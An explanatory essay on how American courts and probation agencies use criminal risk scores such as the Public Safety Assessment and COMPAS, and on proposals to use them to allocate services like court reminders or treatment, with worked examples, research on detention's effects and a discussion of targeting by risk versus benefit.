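# Using Criminal Risk Scores to Allocate Services Instead of Punishment

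## Risk scores in American criminal courts and what they decide

Courts, jails and probation departments in the United States use risk scores in many decisions about people accused or convicted of crimes. A risk score is a number or category that estimates the chance of a future event, most often a missed court date or a new arrest. It is calculated, often by simple addition, from recorded facts such as a person's age, past convictions and past missed hearings. Officials have mostly used the scores for control, to decide whom to hold in jail before trial and whom to watch closely on probation. Some researchers and a few agencies have argued that the same scores should decide who gets help, such as a text message about the next hearing, drug treatment, a visit from an outreach worker, or less strict rules.

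The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a Justice Department survey page, lists six decision points at which states use risk assessment tools: release or detention before trial, programs in jail, programs in prison, discretionary release from prison, parole, and probation. Different staff using different tools can score the same person at several of these points in a single case.

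### Before trial: the Public Safety Assessment

Suppose police in Arizona arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction, for trespassing, and an open charge of driving on a suspended license. Last year he missed a hearing in the trespassing case, and the judge issued a bench warrant, which is an order to arrest him. He is in the pretrial period, between arrest and the end of the case, when the law presumes him innocent. A judge must decide whether to release him and on what conditions.

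Arizona's courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed in 2013. In most places, staff check local databases for nine facts about the person, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that helps courts adopt the tool. Because all nine come from records, the score can be ready before anyone has talked to the person. Researchers picked the facts by analyzing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to the project's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Each fact adds points toward one or more of three outcomes: failure to appear (missing a required court date), a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. The project published all the point values in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The man's points are below, with a dash where a fact does not count toward an outcome.

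| Fact | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent charge and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
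| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court before that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Changing one answer at a time shows what drives the result. Without last year's missed hearing, his score for missing court would drop from 4 to 3 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 4. Without the driving charge, which no court has ruled on yet, his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 3, because a pending charge carries more points than anything else on that scale. Turning 23 would lower it from 5 to 4. The seriousness of the present charge has little effect on the scores. A 19-year-old with a clean record who is arrested for robbery gets three points on the violence scale, one short of the flag, and the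 lowest possible score for missing court.

Earlier tools that drew on several jurisdictions' data added the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime into one raw score, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, a background paper on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA's conditions of use (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022) instead require courts to report its three results separately, compute them by software and never by hand, and show the answers to all nine factors on every report. Separate results matter for allocating services because a merged score doesn't show which risk is higher. Someone who is likely to miss a hearing may need a reminder or a ride, but a reminder will probably do little for someone whose main risk is a new arrest.

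Under the project's guidance, the judge, prosecutor, defense lawyer and defendant should all receive the scores, but the judge still decides. A bench card for New Orleans judges from the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court (2024) describes the PSA as one more tool to guide decisions about detention, release and conditions.

Local officials decide what consequences follow from a pretrial risk score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises each jurisdiction to convene judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, and jail, pretrial and victim-services staff. They fill in a grid that assigns a release level to each combination of scores on two scales. A second table lists what each level involves: court-date notices, monthly criminal-record checks, check-ins by phone or in person, and sometimes electronic monitoring. A jurisdiction's first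 committee does not yet know how often local people with each score succeed, though about 90 percent of people with the lowest scores did in the data behind the tool. All the sample tables in the guide give court-date notices to everyone, reserve monitoring for the people most likely to fail, and leave out money bail. Davis County, Utah's *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* gives people at levels 4 and 5 extra reminders, "supportive assistance", or both. A pretrial score can therefore already direct help to someone, but the same box in the grid also assigns that person check-ins.

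The grid applies only to people whom a judge has already decided to release. Courts that adopted the PSA before 2018 used an older table, the Decision Making Framework, which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges them to drop it, to remove any recommendation of detention or money bail, and to stop automatically moving people to a stricter level because of the charge. It also advises against coloring the high-score boxes orange or red, arguing that most people in them will succeed and that the color needlessly alarms decision makers. By contrast, a sample matrix from the Bureau of Justice Assistance presumes detention for violent felony charges.

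Judges also depart from the table. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* summarizes a study of a pretrial tool in a court that assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could isolate the judges' effect. Some judges followed the recommendations far more often than others, and those who departed from them often gave criminal history and the grade of the charge more weight against defendants than the tool did. The researchers estimated that if all judges followed the recommendations at a high rate, racial disparities would shrink with no effect on public safety.

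### What the outcome data record

The PSA predicts events that court clerks and police record. Its coding rules, *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), define a failure to appear as a missed pretrial hearing for which the court issued an arrest warrant. New criminal activity means an arrest for any criminal or traffic offense that could carry jail time. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* counts a citation or a summons as an arrest. The data therefore omit crimes that police never hear about and include arrests that prosecutors drop the next morning. Failures to appear also depend on the judge, since one judge may issue a warrant when a defendant is late and another may only reschedule the hearing.

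The inputs come from the same records as the outcomes, so a single event can count several times. For example, a 30-year-old with no record might forget a hearing and later be arrested on the warrant. Under the 2018 rules, the original charge counts as pending and the forgotten hearing counts as a missed date. Together they raise this person's scores from the lowest on both scales to a 4 for missing court and a 3 for new arrest, with no conviction and no new crime. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* raises the related concern that relying heavily on criminal history inflates minority defendants' scores, because local policing and charging bring them into the records more often.

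A missed court date is also a poor proxy for flight. *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, describes a Crime and Justice Institute survey of people booked into jail on missed-court warrants in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. Among those who gave a single reason, 32 percent said they had not known about the hearing, 28 percent said they had no transportation, and 19 percent said they forgot. Fear of court was among the least common answers. The survey may understate deliberate absence, because people in jail have reason not to admit to avoiding a judge, and it could not include anyone who had fled and not been found. People with more serious charges more often said they stayed away on purpose. Still, it seems that a message or bus fare might have prevented a large share of these absences.

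### After conviction: scores that ask about needs

If the man pleads guilty, a score may inform his sentence in some states. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in its 2016 Loomis ruling, let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial set of risk and needs scales. If the judge chooses probation, the man's probation officer scores him again. Arizona uses a statewide Offender Screening Tool for this and a follow-up version for reassessments, according to a state-by-state list from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, a 2017 survey with answers from 43 states, found that 78 percent of states had standardized their probation tools statewide, but only 27 percent had done so for their pretrial tools. It also shows that the same probation score informs the case plan, the choice of programs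 and the level of supervision.

Tools for people under sentence commonly cover matters that the PSA leaves out, such as work and drug use, because of how risk assessment developed. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual division of that history into four generations. From the 1920s, trained clinicians interviewed people to choose treatment for them, with no statistical check on their judgment. That approach lost favor in the 1970s, when critics found it subjective and inaccurate and many officials had come to believe that no treatment worked. It was replaced by a statistical formula based on age and criminal history, which predict well but which no program can change. In the 1980s reformers added changeable facts such as employment and substance abuse, accepting that many of these predicted less well, because they gave staff something to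 work on. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) gives the Level of Service Inventory–Revised as an example of such a tool. The newest generation, which includes COMPAS, combines the score with a treatment plan. Public Safety Canada's *Offender assessment and case management* describes structured plans for supervising officers, based on the assessment.

Older methods remained in use as newer ones were developed. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) dates from 2013 but uses the same inputs as the 1970s formulas, and a defendant cannot lower his score by completing a course or treatment.

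The tools that include needs grew up with a doctrine called risk-needs-responsivity, which the Canadian psychologists D. A. Andrews and James Bonta set out with colleagues in 1990. *The recent past and near future of risk and/or need assessment* (Andrews, Bonta and Wormith, 2006) describes the doctrine as directing treatment to higher-risk people and targeting their "criminogenic needs", meaning changeable circumstances that contribute to offending, such as drug use. Under the doctrine, staff should generally use cognitive-behavioral and social-learning methods, which train people in different habits of thought and conduct, and adapt treatment to each person's learning style and motivation.

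Under this doctrine, a high score is a reason to give someone more services. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* says that people at high risk with many changeable needs should get the strongest rehabilitation efforts, and people at low risk minimal ones. Andrews and Bonta, in *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice Policy and Practice*, proposed the model as an alternative to thirty years of "get tough" policy that had failed to reduce reoffending. Public Safety Canada's *Advances in offender risk assessment* recommends the newest tools partly because they may help agencies allocate case-management resources efficiently. Many of these tools were therefore officially meant to allocate services well before the current debate about them.

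The idea has since spread to the pretrial stage. The guide to the PSA's release matrix says the risk principle (serving higher-risk people first) seems to apply there. It cites two studies in which monitoring increased court appearance among people with moderate or high scores, and two in which monitoring people with low scores had no effect or made outcomes worse. It also acknowledges that studies have not shown that monitoring reduces arrests in any way a judge could use.

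The doctrine did not separate help from control. The high score that puts a probationer first in line for treatment can also put him on the strictest reporting schedule. Scores made for one decision are also used in others. Barabas and colleagues note cases in which judges explained a sentence by citing a needs score meant to guide probation.

### How common pretrial scores are

The best national figure dates from 2019, when Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of counties with at least 25,000 people for *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*. They estimated that 48 percent of these counties used a pretrial risk tool and another 8 percent were planning or introducing one. Among counties with more than half a million people, 72 percent had a tool or were working on one, compared with 49 percent of those under 100,000. The estimate could be too high,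 because the researchers counted a practice as present if any one official in the county reported it, or too low, because in 17 percent of counties the answer was "don't know".

Large counties are more likely to use risk scores, so the share of people affected is higher than the share of counties. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate by the Pretrial Justice Institute that over 60 percent of Americans live where courts use such tools. *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) describes adoption as still increasing but gives no new national count. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide.

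The 2019 survey also covered what courts do with people after release. About 52 percent of counties had electronic monitoring, but only 33 percent had court reminders.

### The COMPAS dispute

Public argument about risk scores has mostly concerned race. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received high scores more often than white defendants. Defenders answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were re-arrested at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent of people with a low score are arrested again. If 50 of 100 people in one group score high, 60 of the 100 will have no new arrest, and 20 of those 60 (33 percent) will have had a high score. If only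 20 of 100 people in the other group score high, 72 will have no new arrest, and 8 of those 72 (11 percent) will have had a high score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have equal re-arrest rates or the predictions are perfect, and much of the later research was about which kind of equality to give up. Barabas and colleagues thought this debate was misplaced because both sides assumed the tools existed to predict, when most had been built to guide treatment as well. They argued that the data would be better used to find out what causes people to reoffend and which interventions would lower the risk.

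## The 2018 proposal to use risk tools to find what helps

Barabas and colleagues argued at a 2018 conference on fairness in algorithms that people should decide what a risk tool is for before they debate how accurate or fair it is. Their complaint about the COMPAS dispute was part of this argument.

Barabas and colleagues argue that a score designed only for prediction can help a judge decide whom not to release, but does little to help her improve anyone's chances. The 22-year-old Arizona defendant scored 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court. The judge can respond by holding him or adding conditions, but she cannot learn from the score whether he missed last year's hearing because the notice went to an old address, because he couldn't leave work, or because he was hiding. Each of those reasons calls for a different response.

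They apply this even to bail hearings, where the judge's task looks most like pure forecasting. A judge who sets money bail, orders check-ins or sends someone to jail is intervening in that person's life and may change what that person does next. So they would evaluate a pretrial tool by whether judges who use it make better decisions about whom to release and on what conditions, not just by whether it predicts better than judges do.

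### Whether jail itself causes later crime

The argument depends heavily on the premise that punishment can raise the risk it responds to. Jail can end a job or break up a household, and either makes a new arrest more likely. A tool that relies on criminal history then rates the person as higher risk without accounting for the punishment's role. The higher score leads to a harsher response, and the person comes back with a longer record.

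Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) describe an invented case in *Making a Murderer*. Terrell is 18, has no record and faces a drug charge. A tool rates him high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man who is said to owe the gang money. A later check of the tool's accuracy would count Terrell as a correct prediction. Tools are usually validated by comparing scores with outcomes, and this method cannot distinguish a crime that the tool only predicted from one that it helped cause.

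In their other example, a mistaken belief becomes true. For decades, judges wrongly think men reoffend more than women with the same record, so they imprison men more often. If prison makes people more likely to offend, men will then reoffend more, and a developer who later analyzes the records will find that sex predicts recidivism. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not conclude that courts should drop the tools. A judge who privately decides that someone is dangerous can have the same effect, and leaves much less to examine.

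How much this matters depends on how much jail changes people. Many courts assign cases to judges by chance, and some judges detain far more people than others, so researchers can estimate the effects of jail by comparing the outcomes of similar defendants who drew strict and lenient judges. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this design in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty, and reduced formal employment. It had no net effect on future crime.

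That zero is the sum of two effects. Detention prevents some offenses before the case ends, because people in jail can't commit crimes on the street. But according to *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, some research finds more crime afterwards among the people courts detained. Suppose a court holds 100 people, 16 of whom would have been arrested again before trial. If so many lose jobs and apartments while in jail that 10 extra people are arrested in later years, the court has prevented 16 arrests and caused 10. If 16 extra people are arrested, detention has not improved safety, and the 100 people have still lost their wages.

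A more recent American estimate shows more harm from jail. DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, studied three jail systems in two states and found that a week or more of detention raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50 percent, and the odds of conviction by 36 percent. If 20 of 100 people would have missed court or been arrested without detention, a 50 percent rise in odds means about 27 would with it. The researchers compared changes over time in people who were and weren't detained, and adjusted for recorded differences between them. This is weaker evidence than comparing people randomly assigned to judges, since a judge may detain someone for a reason that isn't in the data. But the result held for stays of more than one day and more than three.

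Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The US Pretrial System*, reviewed this research and concluded that American courts should detain far fewer people. They found that detention reduces missed court dates, but not enough to justify the earnings and government benefits that detainees lose.

The strongest contrary result comes from *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment* (Jaramillo and Mejía, 2026), which also relied on the chance assignment of judges, using police and court records from Bogotá, Colombia, for 2008 to 2018. Detention reduced the chance of re-arrest by 9 percentage points, or about a third. The reduction was mostly among repeat offenders and people accused of property crimes, and it was larger after longer stays. Jail may have made punishment feel more real to them or broken up their criminal networks. Nobody has shown why Bogotá differs from American cities, so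 the finding that jail causes crime can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

For prison after conviction, the evidence is more mixed. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that reviewed the research, found a substantial group of studies in which more crime after release eventually offset the crime prevented during imprisonment. The reviewer had doubts about some of those studies, and one persuasive exception came from Norway, where prisons put more effort into rehabilitation. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, found in Philadelphia court records that longer sentences led to more incarceration later, even after controlling for the usual predictors. Studies comparing people assigned by chance to harsher or more lenient judges mostly show that a prison term changes reoffending little in either direction.

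The premise is therefore fairly well supported for American pretrial detention and less so for prison. Even the good pretrial studies measure jail's effect only on people whom some judges would hold and others would release, so they can't show its effect on people whom every judge would hold.

### Three complaints about regression

Developers build nearly all risk tools with regression, which uses records of past cases to find the weight for each fact that best reproduces who had a new arrest. A fact gets weight if it improves the forecast, for whatever reason. This is harmless when staff want only the forecast, but it causes problems when they read the weighted facts as a list of things to fix. The needs sections of tools such as the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) encourage that reading. Barabas and colleagues raise three objections.

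They object that developers treat the same needs as universal. Much of the theory and data behind the tools comes from white men, although researchers have described different routes into crime for women, through childhood sexual abuse, addiction and lack of work. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, an Australian study of women imprisoned for serious violence, partially supports this objection. Four of the eight scales in a later version of the LSI-R were statistically significantly related to recidivism: criminal history, family and marital problems, alcohol and drugs, and an antisocial pattern of behavior. The other four, which cover work and education, leisure, companions and attitudes, still predicted recidivism reasonably well by a different measure. The women in the study are an unusual group, so a probation office should be careful about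 applying the result to the people it supervises.

They also object that the tools confine needs to individual psychology. Some of the scholars behind the best-known tools dismissed the idea that the "roots of crime are buried deep in structured inequality" as a myth, because antisocial thinking distinguishes people with new arrests from people without them better than social class does. Prins and Reich (2018), in *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?*, reply that this confuses the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals. If everyone in a jail is poor, poverty may be the main reason they are there, but it will still predict nothing when they are compared with one another.

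Other researchers have come to similar conclusions. According to *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context*, criminologists keep finding that how many risk factors a person has matters more than which ones. This is easier to explain if the factors mostly reflect where and how someone lives than if each is a separate cause to treat. *From risky individuals to risky systems* describes risk-needs-responsivity as still the dominant framework in corrections, and all three of the framework's principles concern the individual.

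The remaining complaint, that staff mistake correlates for causes, matters most for anyone who wants to provide help. Barabas and colleagues illustrate it with an example from Prins and Reich. Heavy policing produces more re-arrests and also makes people resent the police, and an assessor would record that resentment as antisocial thinking.

A hypothetical example shows how the mistake happens. Of 200 people on probation, 100 live in a heavily policed neighborhood and 100 in a lightly policed one. In the heavily policed neighborhood, 80 of them resent the police, and the re-arrest rate is 50% among both the resentful and the rest. In the lightly policed one, 20 resent the police, and the re-arrest rate is 10% for both groups.

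| | On probation | Re-arrested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent the police | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Do not | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Everyone | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Resentment of the police looks like an excellent predictor of re-arrest, so a probation department might reasonably buy a course that changes that attitude. Even if the course worked so well that nobody resented the police any more, they would still re-arrest 50 people in the first neighborhood and 10 in the second, the same total of 60 as before. If police treated the first neighborhood like the second, the total would drop to 20.

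An analyst who knew each person's neighborhood could correct this error by adding it to the regression, and the weight on resentment would vanish. But the tools record a great deal about the person and almost nothing about the police. Adding more facts can also mislead. Suppose a training course reduces arrests by getting people jobs. If the model includes both the course and the job, the whole reduction will be attributed to the job, and the course will appear useless. To avoid this, analysts have to know which facts come before the intervention and which result from it, and a procedure that looks only for good predictors won't separate the two.

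Prins and Reich's example is hypothetical, but Prins later studied whether the justice system produces the traits that assessors score. According to Columbia Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, he analyzed data on 500 public school boys followed from age 7 to 28 and concluded that the tools cannot fully distinguish a person's propensities from the effects of earlier contact with the justice system. Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment* also covers the study and reports that arrests and convictions led to more antisocial attitudes, behavior and friends.

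Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, examined the questionnaires and scoresheets of tools that courts use at sentencing. One of these tools, the LSI-R, includes the item "unfavorable attitude toward convention". Karp found that items about attitudes and associates correlate only weakly with recidivism, that nobody has shown attitudes or associates to cause it, and that including the items has made forecasts worse. These findings don't quite fit the policing example, in which attitudes predict re-arrest well. They are more damaging to the tools, though, because if the questions don't improve forecasts, forecasting can't justify asking them.

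Needs scales can forecast reoffending accurately without identifying what would reduce it. *Agency, Criminogenic Risk and Needs, and Recidivism*, a study of 14,000 people, found that those in the highest category were 13 times more likely to reoffend than those in the lowest. But the researchers did not track changes in people's needs, so the study cannot show that reducing a need reduces the risk.

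### Machine learning for questions, trials for answers

Barabas and colleagues would still use machine learning, but at an earlier stage, to search records for facts that strongly predict recidivism. Researchers would then treat each fact as a possible cause, design an intervention that acts on it, and randomly assign people to the intervention or a comparison group. If the outcomes differ, the intervention caused the difference. A trial can also show how much of an intervention to give and when, such as whether therapy works better early or late in a sentence, which can't be learned from a regression weight.

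The 2018 proposal takes as its example a randomized trial in Philadelphia that gave low-risk people lighter probation. Where a trial is impossible or unethical, the proposal suggests comparing similar people in existing records. It cites a Florida study that matched defendants released with and without electronic monitoring. The study found fewer new crimes among those monitored, with the smallest reduction among violent offenders.

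Other reformers want something simpler, to use the scores agencies already have to decide who gets services. *Reflections on Criminal Justice Reform* sets out this view and its underlying assumption that meeting needs correlated with crime will reduce crime. It cites the criminologist Edward Latessa and colleagues, who found that interventions reduced recidivism among high-risk people and increased it among low-risk people.

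These two ideas rest on different assumptions. A clerk who sends extra text messages to everyone above a certain score needs only evidence that the texts help people with high scores. The ingredients of the score don't have to cause missed hearings. No program can change a defendant's age, but if young defendants miss more hearings and texts work on them, a score based partly on age picks the right people. The complaint about causes applies mainly to a caseworker who sees a high mark for antisocial attitudes and assigns a class to fix them.

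Under the 2018 proposal, courts might end up not scoring defendants at all. If trials showed that a reminder helps nearly everyone and costs almost nothing, a court could send one to every defendant.

### The case for forecasting

In 2015 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer had argued the opposite, that policy researchers spent too much effort on causes and too little on prediction. Their example, as Laufer retells it, is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, which people can do well without knowing what causes rain. They thought many public decisions, including bail, were similar.

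The umbrella comparison has some merit. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone already knows what an umbrella does. The short-run effects of jail are also known, since a detained person can't skip court or rob a shop. The court doesn't know what the defendant would do if released, and a forecast can estimate that. Barabas and colleagues reply that jail also has later effects, whereas an umbrella doesn't affect later weather. A court could partly allow for this by counting the harms of detention against every decision to detain. It would then hold fewer people, but it would still have to choose which ones, and a better forecast would still help.

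Dobbie and Yang think that detention does a great deal of harm and that judges might use algorithms to reduce detention, pretrial crime and racial disparities at the same time. So one can accept most of the 2018 argument about harm and still want judges to have good predictions, which makes the disagreement narrower than the title *Interventions over Predictions* suggests.

A court needs more than a forecast to choose between kinds of help, because no one knows in advance what a bus pass or a drug program will do for a given person. Dobbie and Yang report that in 2009, among felony defendants released in the 75 largest counties, 17 percent missed a court date but only 3 percent had still not returned a year later. An excellent forecast of missed dates would flag both the people who returned within a year and those who did not. To learn which people would come back after a phone call, the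 court would have to try calling them.

### Laufer's objection

Laufer began by studying the trade-off between accuracy and transparency in risk tools, and ended by doubting that accurate prediction belonged in criminal policy at all. Laufer sympathizes with Barabas and colleagues but argues in the thesis that they have not moved as far from prediction as they think. Their algorithm still searches for whatever best predicts recidivism, and they would often measure success in their trials by recidivism too. Recidivism is a label that officials attach to people, and it depends on whom police search, whom prosecutors charge and whom juries convict.

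Laufer gives a deliberately extreme example in which the criminal justice system labels every Black defendant, and nobody else, a recidivist. A tool that only detected race would then make perfect forecasts and pass both fairness tests from the COMPAS dispute. The newer data on needs have the same problem, because whether someone counts as unemployed or mentally ill depends on earlier decisions by employers and psychiatrists.

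Random assignment solves part of this problem. In a large enough trial, both groups have about the same share of heavily policed people, so biased policing alone can't explain a difference between them. But the result can still be misleading if the program changes how closely officials watch people. A program with weekly check-ins may prevent offenses but also detect more of those that still occur, so its arrest figures could look no better than the comparison group's.

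The distortion also arises when agencies compare effects across groups. Suppose a job program prevents ten offenses in each of two neighborhoods, but police make an arrest for half of all offenses in the first and a tenth in the second. There will be five fewer arrests in the first neighborhood and one fewer in the second. An agency that sends money where the measured benefit is largest will favor the first, even though the program prevents as many offenses in the second. People whom police rarely catch will also look as though they need no help.

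Pennsylvania's sentencing commission switched from counting arrests to counting convictions after public opposition, but this shifts the problem to prosecutors and courts. A better remedy is to measure more outcomes. Laufer points out that studies validating the tools usually follow re-arrest for a year or two and ignore family, work and income. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used tax records to measure how detention affected employment, and a trial could do the same. Employment records have their own biases, but these are unlikely to match those of the local police.

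Laufer also worries that staff who learn which people respond to treatment will learn which people don't, and could use that as grounds for locking them up. In 1982 the criminologists Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse proposed something close to this under the name "selective incapacitation", which meant using statistics to identify and confine the most dangerous offenders. Better data won't remove this worry, because only a rule about permitted uses could limit what a judge does with a trial's results.

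### Where the proposal is weakest

In the 2018 proposal, the trials are a sounder step than the machine learning. An algorithm that looks for strong predictors will miss whatever nearly everyone in the data has in common, as Prins and Reich argue about poverty. It also can't identify a useful change in policing if the records contain only facts about defendants. In the policing example, it would rank resentment near the top, and researchers might spend several years and a large grant testing the useless course. The trial would show that the course doesn't work, but nothing in the procedure would lead researchers to look at policing.

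Surveys are a cheaper way to get ideas. When a jail survey in Kentucky and Utah asked people why they had missed court, their answers suggested reminders and bus fare. Barabas and colleagues recommend combining statistics with interviews and fieldwork, though they give this much less space than the algorithms. Testing something other than individual treatment, such as lighter policing, would also take a different kind of trial. A city would have to randomly assign whole neighborhoods, and it would be hard to get a police chief to agree to that.

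Randomized trials of criminal justice interventions are rare. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 percent of evaluations were randomized. They say this is because jails and prisons are short of resources, funders prefer quick analyses of existing data, and some people think it wrong to deny a vulnerable group a service for the sake of an experiment. They answer that medicine faces the same problem with higher stakes, and regulators still won't approve a new drug without trials. The ethical objection is also weaker where an agency has too few places for everyone who qualifies, since some people will go without however it chooses.

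## Choosing whom to help: highest risk or greatest benefit

An agency with fewer places than eligible people has to choose among them, even if it never writes down a rule. Suppose a pretrial office has 300 people awaiting trial and can pay a caseworker to call 100 of them before their hearings. The office could call the people most likely to miss court, or the people whose chance of missing court a call would reduce the most. These will often be the same people, but the office can't tell whether they are from an ordinary risk score.

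### The two rules

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each person two possible outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a defendant misses court and 0 if he appears. Y(0) is his outcome if nobody calls him, and Y(1) is his outcome if the caseworker does. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can know what difference a call made to a particular defendant. Researchers can only estimate the average difference among people who share recorded facts X, such as age and past missed hearings.

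The baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], is the share of people with characteristics X who would miss court without a call. The treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], is how much a call changes that share. Because Y is a bad outcome, the treatment effect is negative when calls work, and the benefit is the size of the drop. If 40 of 100 similar people would miss court without calls and 30 would miss it with them, the baseline risk is 40 percent, the treatment effect is −10 percentage points and the benefit is 10 points.

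Targeting by risk means ranking people by baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X]. Targeting by benefit means ranking them by how much the service is expected to reduce that risk, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Either way, the office offers places from the top of the list until they run out, so it helps everyone above some cutoff.

The table divides the 300 defendants into three groups of 100. The last two columns show how many missed hearings the caseworker would prevent by calling everyone in a group, under different assumptions about how calls work.

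| Group of 100 | Baseline risk | Prevented if effects are uneven | Prevented if calls cut every risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 2 | 12 |
| Middle risk | 40% | 10 | 8 |
| Low risk | 10% | 1 | 2 |

With the uneven effects, an office that targets by risk gives all its places to the high-risk group and prevents 2 missed hearings. Targeting by benefit means calling the middle group, which prevents 10. Choosing people at random would prevent about 4, so targeting by risk does worse than using no score, even when the score is accurate. If calls cut everyone's risk by a fifth, ranking by risk is the right approach, and calling the high-risk group prevents 12.

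Calls could plausibly work better for one group than the other. The people at 60 percent may include many who sleep outdoors and have no working phone, while the people at 40 percent may mostly forget their hearings. But ranking by risk still works when the effects differ a fair amount. The high-risk group starts with one and a half times the middle group's risk, so if calls remove a fifth of the high-risk group's missed hearings, they would have to remove more than 30 percent of the middle group's before it made sense to call the middle group first.

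The risk principle in corrections is therefore a claim about treatment effects, and it holds if the benefit of help rises with baseline risk. Liu and colleagues describe a special case in which an agency only needs to predict risk. If the help works for practically everyone who would otherwise have the bad outcome, the benefit nearly equals the baseline risk, so choosing people by highest risk and choosing them by greatest benefit select the same people.

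### What an ordinary score estimates

Developers usually fit a score to records of past cases, and those records mix people who got help with people who didn't. The result estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever officials happened to do at the time. If officials had helped a share p of the people with given facts, chosen at random, the score would estimate

E[Y | X] = (1 − p) × E[Y(0) | X] + p × E[Y(1) | X].

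A risk score trained on past records estimates how often people missed court given the services they received, which is neither their baseline risk nor the effect of a service. Suppose 60 percent of a group miss court without a reminder and 40 percent miss it with one. If half of them got reminders, the records will show that 50 percent missed court. A second group in which nobody got a reminder and 50 percent missed court will get the same score, although the first group has a higher baseline risk and is known to respond to reminders.

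Scores also go out of date when the available help changes. Liu and colleagues cite Koepke and Robinson's (2018) argument that tools built on data from before bail reforms and new pretrial services make "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk under the new conditions. A score will instead underestimate risk if a court trains it while running a good reminder program and then cuts the program.

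Officials don't choose whom to help at random. If caseworkers call the defendants who worry them most, those defendants may miss court more often than the others, which would make the calls look harmful even if they helped. Courts also never find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

An agency can estimate baseline risk reasonably well using only records of people who got no help, for example from the years before a program began. Estimating the benefit requires a randomized trial or records detailed enough to account for how officials chose whom to help. Agencies target by risk largely because it is easier to estimate.

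### Unemployment services in Kentucky

A national program that began in 1993 sorts unemployed workers much as a pretrial office might sort defendants. States predict how long each new claimant will draw unemployment benefits, and claimants with long predicted spells must attend services, such as job-search workshops, to keep their benefits. Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, studied the program in Kentucky, where university researchers had built a model that scored each claimant from 1 to 20.

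Local offices filled their places from the highest score down. When an office had places for only some of the claimants with the same score, it chose among them by lottery. Between October 1994 and June 1996, the offices used these lotteries to assign 1,236 people to services and excuse 745. No office had to turn away a high-scoring person to make room for a low-scoring one, which removes much of the usual ethical objection to a trial.

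On average, people the lottery assigned to services drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks, received $143 less, and earned $1,054 more over the following year. The estimate for weeks is probably a little high because of how the state recorded repeat claims. The program cost the state about $12 a person, not counting long courses by outside trainers.

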